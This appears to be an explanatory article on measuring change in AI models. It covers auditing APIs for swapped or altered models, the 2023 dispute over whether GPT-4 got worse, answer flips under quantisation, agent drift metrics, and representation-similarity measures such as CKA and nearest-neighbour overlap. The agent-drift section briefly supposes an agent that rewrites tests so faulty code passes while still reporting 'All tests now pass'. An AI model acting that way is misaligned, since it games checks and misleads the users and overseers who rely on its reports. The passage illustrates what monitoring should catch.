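A p-value of 0.5 contributes 0 to this average, and a very small p-value contributes a very large number. If four prompts give 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.0001, the average is about 637, which corresponds to a combined p-value of about 0.0005. One prompt that reveals a difference is therefore enough, even if the other four show none.

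Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another. For the four advertised models whose costs they examined, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. These results can't be compared fairly with Bruckner's, because he had ten times as many models and at most 15 answers per prompt in each half.

The test can also reject a service that runs the right model with altered settings, such as a hidden instruction or a different temperature. Miao and colleagues say it cannot distinguish these changes from a substituted model. Altered settings and a substituted model may both be a problem for someone trying to reproduce an experiment, but a rejection alone does not show that the company swapped the model.

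### Near-ties and reported probabilities

The choice of prompt can make a small change in the weights easy or almost impossible to detect. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible, and that the first leads the second by *d* in the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. At temperature *T*, the first token has probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)).

If the tokens are tied, each has a probability of 50%. An update that gives the first a lead of 0.01 raises its probability to 50.2% at temperature 1, but to 99.995% at temperature 0.001. If the first token already led by 1, it would appear practically every time at the lower temperature, before and after the update.

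In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for such near-ties by sending a service random short prompts at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. They then repeat a few of these prompts regularly. In tests on deliberately altered models, five prompts with three samples each gave an AUC of 0.90. Hourly checks of this size cost $2.20 a year. The Hamming test reached an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost.

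Over 23 days, 8 of 53 services showed lasting changes. In one case, a public changelog confirmed that Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The cause of most of the other changes is unknown.

Some services report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so a test doesn't need to search for near-ties. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and averaged the logarithms of the reported probabilities for the first token of the reply. This method could detect a single step of further training. Its AUC on altered models was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for answers to 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for the Hamming test. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, reported probabilities.

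A sensitive test needs a rule for ignoring small shifts. One study monitored 189 services for more than four months and counted a change only if it was large both in absolute terms and relative to the service's usual variation. It still found 37 changes. In one case the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text. Comparing the text would have revealed a mismatch that comparing only the probabilities would have missed.

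### Repeating the random draw

The tests described so far allow for the randomness in a model's replies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of it. Common software chooses a token by adding random noise to every token's raw score and taking the highest total. A number called the *seed* determines the noise, so if the service and the tester start from the same seed, a trusted copy of the model should choose the same tokens. In the paper's experiments, it did so more than 98% of the time, and rounding explains most of the exceptions.

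When the tokens differ, the tester measures how much lower the service's token scores than the trusted copy's choice after the noise is added. Rounding errors usually produce small gaps, while altered weights produce larger or more frequent ones. This method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The company has to use the agreed seed unless the tester sets the temperature to 0, which removes the random draw.

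If the company also sends a compressed record of the model's activations, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit weights. But the record only shows that the right model processed the text. A company could write the reply by some other means and then run it through the right model to produce a valid record, though this would save no money because it would still have to do the calculations it was trying to avoid.

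Karvonen and colleagues calibrated their tests on runs of the correct model on different processors and software. For one Qwen model, switching to Hugging Face's software produced differences about as large as those from storing part of the model's working memory at 8-bit precision. They left the Hugging Face runs out of the main baseline because including them would have made the lower precision look normal. They argue that users must decide which differences between implementations are acceptable. A user who accepts both kinds of software may be unable to detect the lower precision with this test.

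## When a model is said to have drifted, what has changed?

A two-sample test can show that a service's replies have changed, but not how. People who complain that a model has drifted usually mean something more specific, such as that it has become worse at maths. Whether the evidence supports that claim depends on which features of the replies the researchers scored.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

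In mid-2023 many users believed that GPT-4, then ChatGPT's most capable model, was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the versions OpenAI released in March and June, and their results seemed to confirm this. In the first version of the paper, they reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. They also submitted its solutions to 50 easy programming problems to an automatic judge, exactly as GPT-4 had returned them. The judge accepted 52% of the March solutions and 10% of the June ones.

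Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored 0%. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 classified almost all of them as prime, and the June version classified almost all of them as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the default guess had changed.

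Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability*, meaning what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its *behaviour* in response to a particular prompt. Companies often adjust a model's behaviour after the main training, and this can suppress a capability without removing it.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000. On the combined set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it did little better than the 50% it would have got by always giving the same answer. But the March version did much better, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor.

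The choice of composite numbers probably explains the difference. About 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, and Narayanan and Kapoor excluded all of these. Someone who called a number composite only when it had one of those endings would score about 84% on the combined set, the same as the March version. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut. Chen and colleagues read eight of its step-by-step answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound, while Narayanan and Kapoor objected that GPT-4 listed possible divisors without trying them.

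The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June version usually gave only its answer. Its replies averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March. When Chen and colleagues didn't ask for steps, the March version scored only 59.6%. Much of the drop therefore came from the June version not following the instruction, and the test doesn't show how well it would have done if it had written out its reasoning.

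The programming result changed even more when Chen and colleagues rescored it. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, so the judge rejected the code. When they scored only the code, GPT-4's score rose from 52% to 70%.

| What Chen and colleagues scored | March | June | What the change supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for prime numbers only | 97.6% | 2.4% | GPT-4's usual answer changed |
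| Answers for primes and composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | With this prompt, GPT-4 no longer told them apart |
| Code exactly as returned | 52% | 10% | Software that runs the replies unedited will fail more often |
| Code with other text removed | 52% | 70% | The code itself did not get worse |

Both programming results are useful. A company whose software runs GPT-4's replies automatically would have had serious trouble in June, while a person who copies code from a chat window might not have noticed anything. The rise to 70% is a difference of nine problems out of 50, too few to be confident that the code improved.

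A capital letter produced an even larger apparent change. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets, and the share of replies that complied fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version, though it still used the brackets, began the word with a capital.

Some news outlets asked in headlines at the time whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

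### Steady accuracy and changed answers

A steady score can also be misleading. In the same study, GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell by only 0.8 percentage points between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call an answer that goes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, a *flip*. If *a* answers out of *n* go from right to wrong and *b* go from wrong to right, then

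change in accuracy = (*b* − *a*) / *n*

flip rate = (*a* + *b*) / *n*.

The two kinds of flip cancel in the first formula and add up in the second. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), 4-bit quantisation flipped 190 (6.37%) of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions about which of two answers was better. Of these, 94 went one way and 96 the other, so its accuracy changed by only 0.07 percentage points.

Dutta and colleagues compared 16-bit models with quantised versions on seven standard tests. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. One 8-bit method caused hardly any flips. On multi-step mathematical word problems, two other methods flipped 12–30% of answers.

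The flips cancel even though each question has several wrong options and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the *top margin*, the gap between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. Models tend to have larger margins when they are right, so compression changes a smaller share of their right answers than of their wrong ones. On one test, 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of Llama2-70b's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

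Suppose that a model with those rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It loses 30 of them, and 53 of its 400 wrong answers change. If half of those 53 land on the right option, it gains about 26, and its accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. (A random choice among three remaining options would be right a third of the time, but a model's second choice is usually better than random.)

*The Vulnerability Window* expresses the effect of the margin as a formula:

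P(flip) = Φ(−|*m*| / σ).

Here *m* is the model's original margin, σ is the typical size of the disturbance that compression causes, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. An answer whose margin equals σ has a 16% chance of flipping, and one whose margin is twice σ has about a 2% chance. In 30 combinations of models and compression methods, at least 88.9% of flipped answers had margins below twice σ. The formula was less accurate for chat models used as judges. It predicted that 23.6% of one small model's decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

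Even an unchanged model flips some answers, because of the rounding differences that Thinking Machines traced to batch size. *Exact on Paper* (2026) found that a small margin predicted which answers would flip after a restart or a reordering of requests, and predicted equally well which would flip under software shortcuts that in theory should not affect the output. Margin predicted flips from 8-bit storage less well, because 8-bit storage also changed some answers with moderate margins. A flip is therefore stronger evidence of a change beyond rounding when the answer was confident than when it was a near-tie, where the evidence is weak.

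Confident answers sometimes flip. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compared a model called Clef-flash with a 4-bit version of it. The 4-bit version flipped 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original was at least 90% confident. Of all its flips, 86% were on the 16.3% of questions where the original was less than 70% confident.

Flips are also a coarse representation. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, and counting these would raise the flip rate on one multiple-choice test by 43%. However, flips closely track differences in the underlying probabilities. On the same test, the flip rate ranked compressed models in almost the same order as KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another (rank correlation 0.981). *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites a study of 19 language models in which the flip rate was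 close to the average total variation distance between the original and compressed models.

Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough for someone whose task closely resembles the test. But they found that models with many flips also did worse in open-ended conversations graded by GPT-4. A business that replaces a model with an equally accurate one may still hear from customers who used to get a right answer and now get a wrong one.

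### Changes in wording and changes in meaning

A common check for free-form text is *Jaccard similarity*, the share of distinct words that two texts have in common. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" share six of seven distinct words and score 0.86. "Children can take this medicine safely" means much the same as the first sentence, but the two share only one of 11 distinct words and score 0.09.

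Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured how much this word-overlap score varies when nothing has changed. For repeated runs of gpt-4o-mini on the same prompt, the average similarity was 0.89 at temperature 0 and 0.52 at temperature 0.7. Treating any score below 0.8 as drift would therefore cause frequent false alarms at the higher temperature. Nicholson tested only two models, and other prompts could give different baselines. Nicholson also warns that word overlap counts harmless paraphrase as drift and can miss subtle changes of meaning.

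In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) got opposite results for words and meaning from the same texts. They collected 6,086 academic abstracts, Reddit posts and news articles by 412 people who had each written for at least five consecutive years. For every document, they gave a language model some keywords, a one-sentence summary and a target length, and asked it to write its own version, so that each author had a matching series of model-written texts.

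Cao and colleagues represented the texts in three ways. The first, TF-IDF, records which words a text uses and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. The second is an embedding from a program called SBERT. The third consists of 20 features of style, sentiment and apparent personality, such as sentence length and agreeableness. Cao and colleagues then averaged each writer's texts for each year, measured the distance from one year's average to the next, and added up these distances.

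The table gives the share of the 412 authors who drifted more than their matching model.

| Representation | DeepSeek | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words (TF-IDF) | 32.8% | 20.1% | 30.6% |
| Meaning (SBERT) | 83.0% | 85.2% | 74.8% |
| Style, sentiment and personality | 75.7% | 82.5% | 97.3% |

If people and models were equally likely to drift more, each figure would be about 50%, and with 412 authors it would seldom fall outside 45% to 55% by chance. The models therefore drifted more than the people in their choice of words, but less in meaning, style and sentiment.

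The result for meaning could have been specific to SBERT, so Cao and colleagues repeated the test with a second embedding model, E5-Large. People still drifted more than each of the six models, although the average share fell to about 68%. The researchers also tested the three models in the table with summaries of the models' own writing from earlier "years". This made little difference for meaning, where the shares were 77–86%, and the models still drifted more than people in words.

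These results compare people with models. They don't show that any model changed over time, because the models' weights stayed the same. The differences between a model's "years" came from the prompts and from random variation in its output. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also favours people, because authors chose new topics as their interests developed, while each model wrote about the topics its author had chosen.

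Researchers also use "drift" for differences between answers to reworded prompts. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, measured these differences with three embedding models and found the same ranking of language models with each. But all three embedding models were versions of SBERT and could share its weaknesses, so Cao and colleagues' use of E5-Large was a more independent check.

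### ChatGPT-5 under an unchanged name

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 in October 2025 under the name gpt-5-chat-latest and compared the results with those of a benchmark that had used the same name in August. In both tests, another model, Kimi K2, played a suggestible user in 20-turn conversations. The 14 opening messages covered subjects such as conspiracy theories and mania.

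GPT-5 graded the replies for four harmful behaviours, including flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, including disagreeing with the user and recommending outside help. It also rated the strength of each instance. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one. By October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor.

Fourteen conversations are a small sample, but ChatGPT-4o's scores stayed roughly the same between the two dates, so a general change in the grader or the simulated user is unlikely to explain the reversal. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name refers to the version of GPT-5 currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI may have replaced that version, but a change to hidden instructions or safety filters could also have altered the replies.

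The size of the change is less certain than its direction. Human graders also scored the October conversations and found only about 2.6 times as much helpful as harmful behaviour. Different graders' scores for individual replies correlated at 0.52, so they often disagreed. Only GPT-5 scored the August conversations, so there is no human estimate of the change.

Totals can also hide when a behaviour occurs. In ChatGPT's own chat window, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 recommended outside help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less often, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. This difference matters for a user who is becoming more delusional. Combining different behaviours in one score can also hide changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that an overall score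 missed changes concentrated in a few traits.

### What an agent does and what it achieves

An agent's final results, the steps it takes and the wording of its messages may change separately. Chen and colleagues tested an agent that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and answer questions. The share of answers that exactly matched the expected answer rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. Formatting caused part of the March failure. In one case GPT-4 correctly found that two people were both Democrats, but the surrounding software couldn't read its reply and returned an error. Scoring the content of GPT-4's replies would probably have shown a smaller improvement.

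*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes separate measures for these aspects of an agent's work. Embeddings compare the meaning of the agent's outputs, and other measures cover which tools it uses, the settings it gives them and how often a person has to correct it. Rath compares the order of its actions using *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Rath tested the measures only in simulations, so the results are not evidence of how often real agents drift.

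Suppose an agent used to fix a bug by searching the code, opening a file, editing it and running the tests. If it now skips the search and still fixes the bug, the edit distance between the old and new action sequences is 1, but the outcome is the same. If it takes all four steps but edits the wrong file, the edit distance is 0 and the bug remains. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* found that sequences built from a few kinds of action resemble one another by chance, so a small edit distance may be only weak evidence that two behaviours match.

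Rath combines 12 such measures into an index that runs from 0 to 1, and counts an agent as drifting if the index stays below 0.75. The three measures of tool use together make up a quarter of the index. If all three fell from 1 to 0 while the others stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75 and the agent would not count as drifting. The rate of human correction makes up only a fifteenth of the index, so the worst possible score on that measure alone would lower it by less than 0.07.

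Success rates can also stay the same while an agent starts doing something its users would object to. An agent that used to repair faulty code might start rewriting the tests so that the faulty code passes. The pass rate and the agent's final message ("All tests now pass") could stay the same. A log of which files the agent edited would show the difference, but a log that recorded only "edit" and "run tests" would not.

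## Why do measures of internal similarity disagree?

A log of an agent's actions doesn't show how the model chose them. Researchers compare two models' activations to find out whether the models process their inputs in the same way, but different similarity measures can give opposite results for the same pair. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt write in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that widely used measures disagree even about whether deep networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

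### Two tables with unmatched columns

Suppose two image models process the same 1,000 photographs. For each model, a researcher can record a layer's activations in a table (a matrix) with one row per photograph and one column per neuron. Each row refers to the same photograph in both tables, but columns in the same position don't correspond, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. The two layers may also have different numbers of neurons.

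Pairing each neuron with its best match in the other model doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose one model has two neurons, with activations (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a dog, and another model's activations are (0.7, 0.7) for the cat and (−0.7, 0.7) for the dog. The first model has a neuron for each animal, while the second has one that responds equally to both, so no pairing of neurons makes the activations match. Yet rotating the first model's activations by 45 degrees produces the second's, and the cat and the dog are equally far apart in both models.

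Whether to ignore such a rotation depends on what the columns mean. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings whose axes represent scales such as "bright" to "dark", where a rotation would mix up the meanings. Most networks have no axes with such meanings, and a later linear layer can undo a rotation. Some researchers therefore argue for ignoring all invertible linear transformations, including those that stretch some directions more than others.

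Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues objected to this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They proved that a measure that ignores all such transformations cannot find meaningful similarities if the layers have more neurons than there are inputs. They also argued that stretching affects training, so two layers that differ in this way are not equivalent in practice.

### Five measures and what they ignore

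In the definitions below, X and Y are the two tables, with *n* inputs each. The analyst usually centres each column first by subtracting its average.

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is often the average of all the correlations. With 1,000 photographs and 4,096 neurons in each network, one can usually choose weights that produce any list of 1,000 values. The sums from the two networks can then be made identical, which gives a correlation of 1 whatever the networks have learned.

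*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, avoids matching columns. For each model, the analyst measures the distance between every pair of inputs, then correlates the two lists of distances. The invariances depend on how the analyst measures distance and correlation. With ordinary (Euclidean) distances and rank correlation, RSA ignores rotation, shifts and uniform scaling.

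*Procrustes distance* is the difference that remains between the tables after the analyst rotates and reflects one to fit the other as closely as possible. It is 0 for a perfect match. Shifts and scaling affect it unless the analyst removes them beforehand.

*Linear CKA*, the most common version of centred kernel alignment, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

XᵀY contains one number for each pairing of a neuron from X with a neuron from Y. Each number is the product of the two neurons' centred activations, summed over all inputs. ‖XᵀY‖² is the sum of the squares of these numbers, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

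*Nearest-neighbour overlap* compares each input's *k* closest neighbours in X with its *k* closest in Y. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common. It depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not on how far away they are.

| Measure | What a perfect score means | Changes that never affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | One table is an invertible linear transformation of the other | Rotation, shifts, uniform or uneven stretching |
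| RSA (ranked distances) | Both models put all pairs of inputs in the same order of distance | Rotation, shifts, uniform scaling |
| Procrustes distance | One table is a rotated or reflected copy of the other | Rotation and reflection |
| Linear CKA | One table is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, apart from shifts | Rotation, shifts, uniform scaling |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Every input has the same *k* neighbours in both models | Anything that keeps those neighbours the same |

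Reordering neurons is a special case of rotation and reflection, so it does not affect any of the five measures. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that two of the measures, RSA and CKA, are formally equivalent once RSA includes the same centring. This equivalence requires matching formulas, and the version of RSA that ranks distances can give quite different scores from CKA.

### Six inputs, two opposite verdicts

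CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap can contradict each other. For example, suppose each model has a single neuron and the inputs are *a* to *f*.

| Example | Model | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trios | X | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| Trios | Y | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |
| Pairs | X | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 200 | 201 |
| Pairs | Y | 0 | 1 | 200 | 201 | 100 | 101 |

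The five measures give these results:

| Measure | Trios | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.25 |
| CCA | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| RSA (ranked distances) | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 4 | 200 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

With one neuron per model, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists. In the trios, both models put *a*, *b* and *c* about 100 units from *d*, *e* and *f*. This gap accounts for almost all the variation, so swapping *b* with *c* and *e* with *f* barely lowers CKA. But the swaps change the nearest neighbour of all six inputs, so the overlap is 0. For example, the nearest neighbour of *a* is *b* in X and *c* in Y.

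In the pairs, every input stays one unit from its partner, so the overlap is 1. But the pair *c*–*d* has swapped positions with *e*–*f*. After centring, the three pairs lie at about −100, 0 and 100 in X, and at −100, 100 and 0 in Y. Multiplying each pair's two positions and adding the products gives 10,000 + 0 + 0, half of the 20,000 that identical lists would give. The correlation is therefore 0.5 and CKA is 0.25.

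The measures are all correct, but they measure different properties of the models. CKA depends mostly on large distances, while one-neighbour overlap depends only on the smallest. Increasing *k*, the number of neighbours compared, from 1 to 2 raises the overlap for the trios from 0 to 1, because each input's two nearest neighbours are the other members of its trio in both models. Anyone using nearest-neighbour overlap must therefore also choose how many neighbours to compare.

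### Changing the score without changing the answers

CKA gives so much weight to large distances that one extreme activation can dominate it. Suppose the network's last layer labels an input "cat" if its activation exceeds 50. If six inputs have activations of 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103, the last three are labelled "cat". Changing 103 to 1,000 leaves all six labels the same, but CKA between the old and new activations is only 0.32. Nearest-neighbour overlap remains 1 because every input keeps its nearest neighbour.

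Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity in Deep Learning*, found that such manipulation also works on trained networks, in some cases changing CKA greatly with little effect on what the network did. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that two networks behave differently. Networks with a high CKA can also behave differently. In the trios, a last layer with its cut-off at 2 would give *b* and *c* opposite labels in the two models, despite a CKA of 0.999.

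In neuroscience, researchers record activity in a brain region while a person or animal looks at pictures, then rank artificial networks by how closely their activations match the recordings. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) report in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that Soni and colleagues (2024) found that the choice of measure can profoundly change conclusions about which networks best match the brain.

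The six-input examples can illustrate such a reversal. If the brain recording were (0, 1, 3, 100, 101, 103), a network with activations (0, 3, 1, 100, 103, 101) would rank first by CKA, scoring 0.999 against 0.32 for a network with activations (0, 1, 3, 100, 101, 1,000). By one-neighbour overlap, however, the second network would score 1 and the first 0. A researcher studying whether the brain region separates broad categories might prefer the first network, while one studying fine distinctions within a category might prefer the second.

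Some measures are also less reliable on brain recordings, which usually cover few pictures. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that standard CKA can mislead when a table has many more columns than rows. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) found that networks' scores for matching brain recordings correlated weakly, and sometimes negatively, with their scores for matching people's behaviour. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) describes the choice of measure as a commitment to what one cares about in the two systems, and this applies even to researchers who report only one score without explaining their choice.

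### The claim that models are converging

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow more capable, their internal representations become more alike, even if one network processes text and another images. They suggested that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that appearances reflect a single underlying world.

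Comparing a language model with a vision model requires inputs that both can process. Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures, giving the picture to the vision model and the caption to the language model. Each pair fills the same row in both tables. They could then check whether two pictures that lie close together in the vision model, such as two pictures of bridges, have captions that lie close together in the language model. Similarity increased with the models' capability, whether measured by CKA or by nearest-neighbour overlap.

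Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions from Wikipedia. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, for 204 combinations. The raw scores rose with the language models' capability, as before. But more capable models also tend to have wider layers and more of them, and Gröger and colleagues showed that both can raise a similarity score even when there is no real similarity.

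### How wide layers raise the score

Suppose that two models' activations are unrelated, and that each neuron's activations are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance between a neuron in one model and a neuron in the other is then 0. In a sample of *n* inputs, the measured covariance will usually be slightly positive or negative. CKA squares these covariances, so the chance values add up instead of cancelling.

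To find their expected size, take the products of the two neurons' activations. Each product has an expected square of 1, and the cross terms average out to 0, so the sum of *n* products has an expected square of *n*. Centring the columns reduces this to *n* − 2 + 1 = *n* − 1. The covariance is the sum divided by *n* − 1, so its expected square is (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1)², or 1/(*n* − 1). If the layers have d_x and d_y neurons, there are d_x d_y such covariances, and the expected total of their squares is

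d_x d_y / (*n* − 1).

This total is the numerator of CKA after dividing the top and bottom of the formula by (*n* − 1)², which leaves the score unchanged. When both layers have *d* neurons, the denominator is about *d* + *d*²/*n*, where the first term comes from the neurons' own variances. Unrelated activations therefore have a CKA of roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for layers of 128 neurons, 0.50 for 1,024 neurons and 0.80 for 4,096.

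These figures are too high for most trained networks, because their neurons' activations are correlated and so contain fewer independent values. The baseline still tends to rise with width, but how much depends on the network.

Width can also exaggerate a real similarity. Gröger and colleagues give a mathematical example in which two models share part of their signal, so that CKA calculated from unlimited inputs would be, say, 0.25. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the layers grow wider, the measured CKA approaches 1. This happens because all the inputs to a very wide layer with independent neurons end up almost equally far from one another, so both models arrange them in nearly the same way.

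Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between networks approaches 1 as their layers get wider. Wider networks may learn more similar internal representations, but part of the increase could come from the effect of width on the measure itself.

Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If the two models are unrelated, an input's *k* neighbours in Y are a random selection from the other *n* − 1 inputs. Each of its *k* neighbours in X therefore has a chance of *k*/(*n* − 1) of being among them. The expected number of shared neighbours is *k* × *k*/(*n* − 1), and dividing by *k* gives an expected overlap of

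*k* / (*n* − 1).

With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is just under 1%. The formula doesn't include the number of neurons, so a wider model gains no advantage.

In the six-input examples, both baselines are 1/5, so the CKA of 0.25 for the pairs is only slightly above the average for randomly ordered activations. An overlap of 0 for the trios isn't strong evidence of a mismatch, since it could easily occur by chance with so few inputs.

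### How picking the best layers raises the score

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should correspond to which layer of a vision model, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

The more comparisons there are, the higher the best one will tend to be, even for unrelated models. If each of 100 independent comparisons had a 5% chance of exceeding some value, at least one would exceed it 99.4% of the time. Gröger and colleagues prove that if *M* is the number of comparisons, μ their average score and σ a measure of their random spread, the expected maximum for unrelated models is at most

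μ + *C*σ√(log *M*),

where *C* is a constant. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so real comparisons are not independent and the inflation is smaller than for independent ones. It still gives deeper models an advantage. In a simulation with purely random activations, the highest CKA was clearly greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the scores would be if the captions did not belong to the pictures. They proceed as follows:

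1. Compare all pairs of layers and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
3. Compare all pairs of layers again and record the highest score.
4. Repeat the shuffling several hundred times.
5. Find the value τ below which about 95% of the recorded scores fall.

The corrected score is then

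(observed − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if the observed score is below τ. This resembles the earlier correction for chance agreement between models' answers, except that it subtracts a high chance score instead of the average one. Suppose that a small pair of models and a large pair both have a raw score of 0.60. If τ is 0.20 for the small models and 0.50 for the large ones, their corrected scores are 0.50 and 0.20.

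Shuffling removes only the link between pictures and captions. It preserves the layer widths, the correlations between neurons and the search for the best pair of layers, so the same procedure works for any measure without a new formula. Unrelated models get a corrected score above 0 at most 5% of the time, provided the inputs are interchangeable. If the pictures came in groups, such as ten photographs of each building, the shuffling would have to account for the groups.

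Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest score does not work, because taking the maximum inflates the score again. For CKA, the method agreed closely with an existing formula that removes the effect of width.

To see whether the models were still converging, Gröger and colleagues calculated how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw score | Correlation with capability, corrected score |
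|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with the formula for width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from only 48 of the 204 combinations, because the shuffling takes longer for that measure.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but that there is little evidence that their overall arrangements of inputs are converging. They call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. Results for video and text showed the same pattern.

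The evidence that nearest neighbours converge is stronger than the evidence against overall convergence. A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86 but still positive, and the amount of the trend that remains differs considerably between the two versions of CKA in the table. All 204 combinations were also more similar than chance by both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. The correction therefore weakened or removed the increase in overall similarity with capability, but it did not show that the models' overall arrangements were unrelated.

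Gröger and colleagues present their hypothesis as a weaker form of the Platonic one, because two identical arrangements must have identical neighbours. But two nearly identical arrangements can have different neighbours. The trios have a CKA of 0.999 and share no nearest neighbours, so CKA can rise without a rise in neighbour overlap.

### Neighbours or distances?

Gröger and colleagues also used a version of CKA that counts only inputs that are very close together. After correction, it showed almost no similarity. They inferred that models place the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. However, so few pairs of inputs are that close that the test may have had little power to detect similar distances.

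*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the main comparison confounds two differences between the measures. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, while CKA is global and uses numerical values. When overlap rises with capability and CKA does not, the reason could be either the scale or the use of numerical values.

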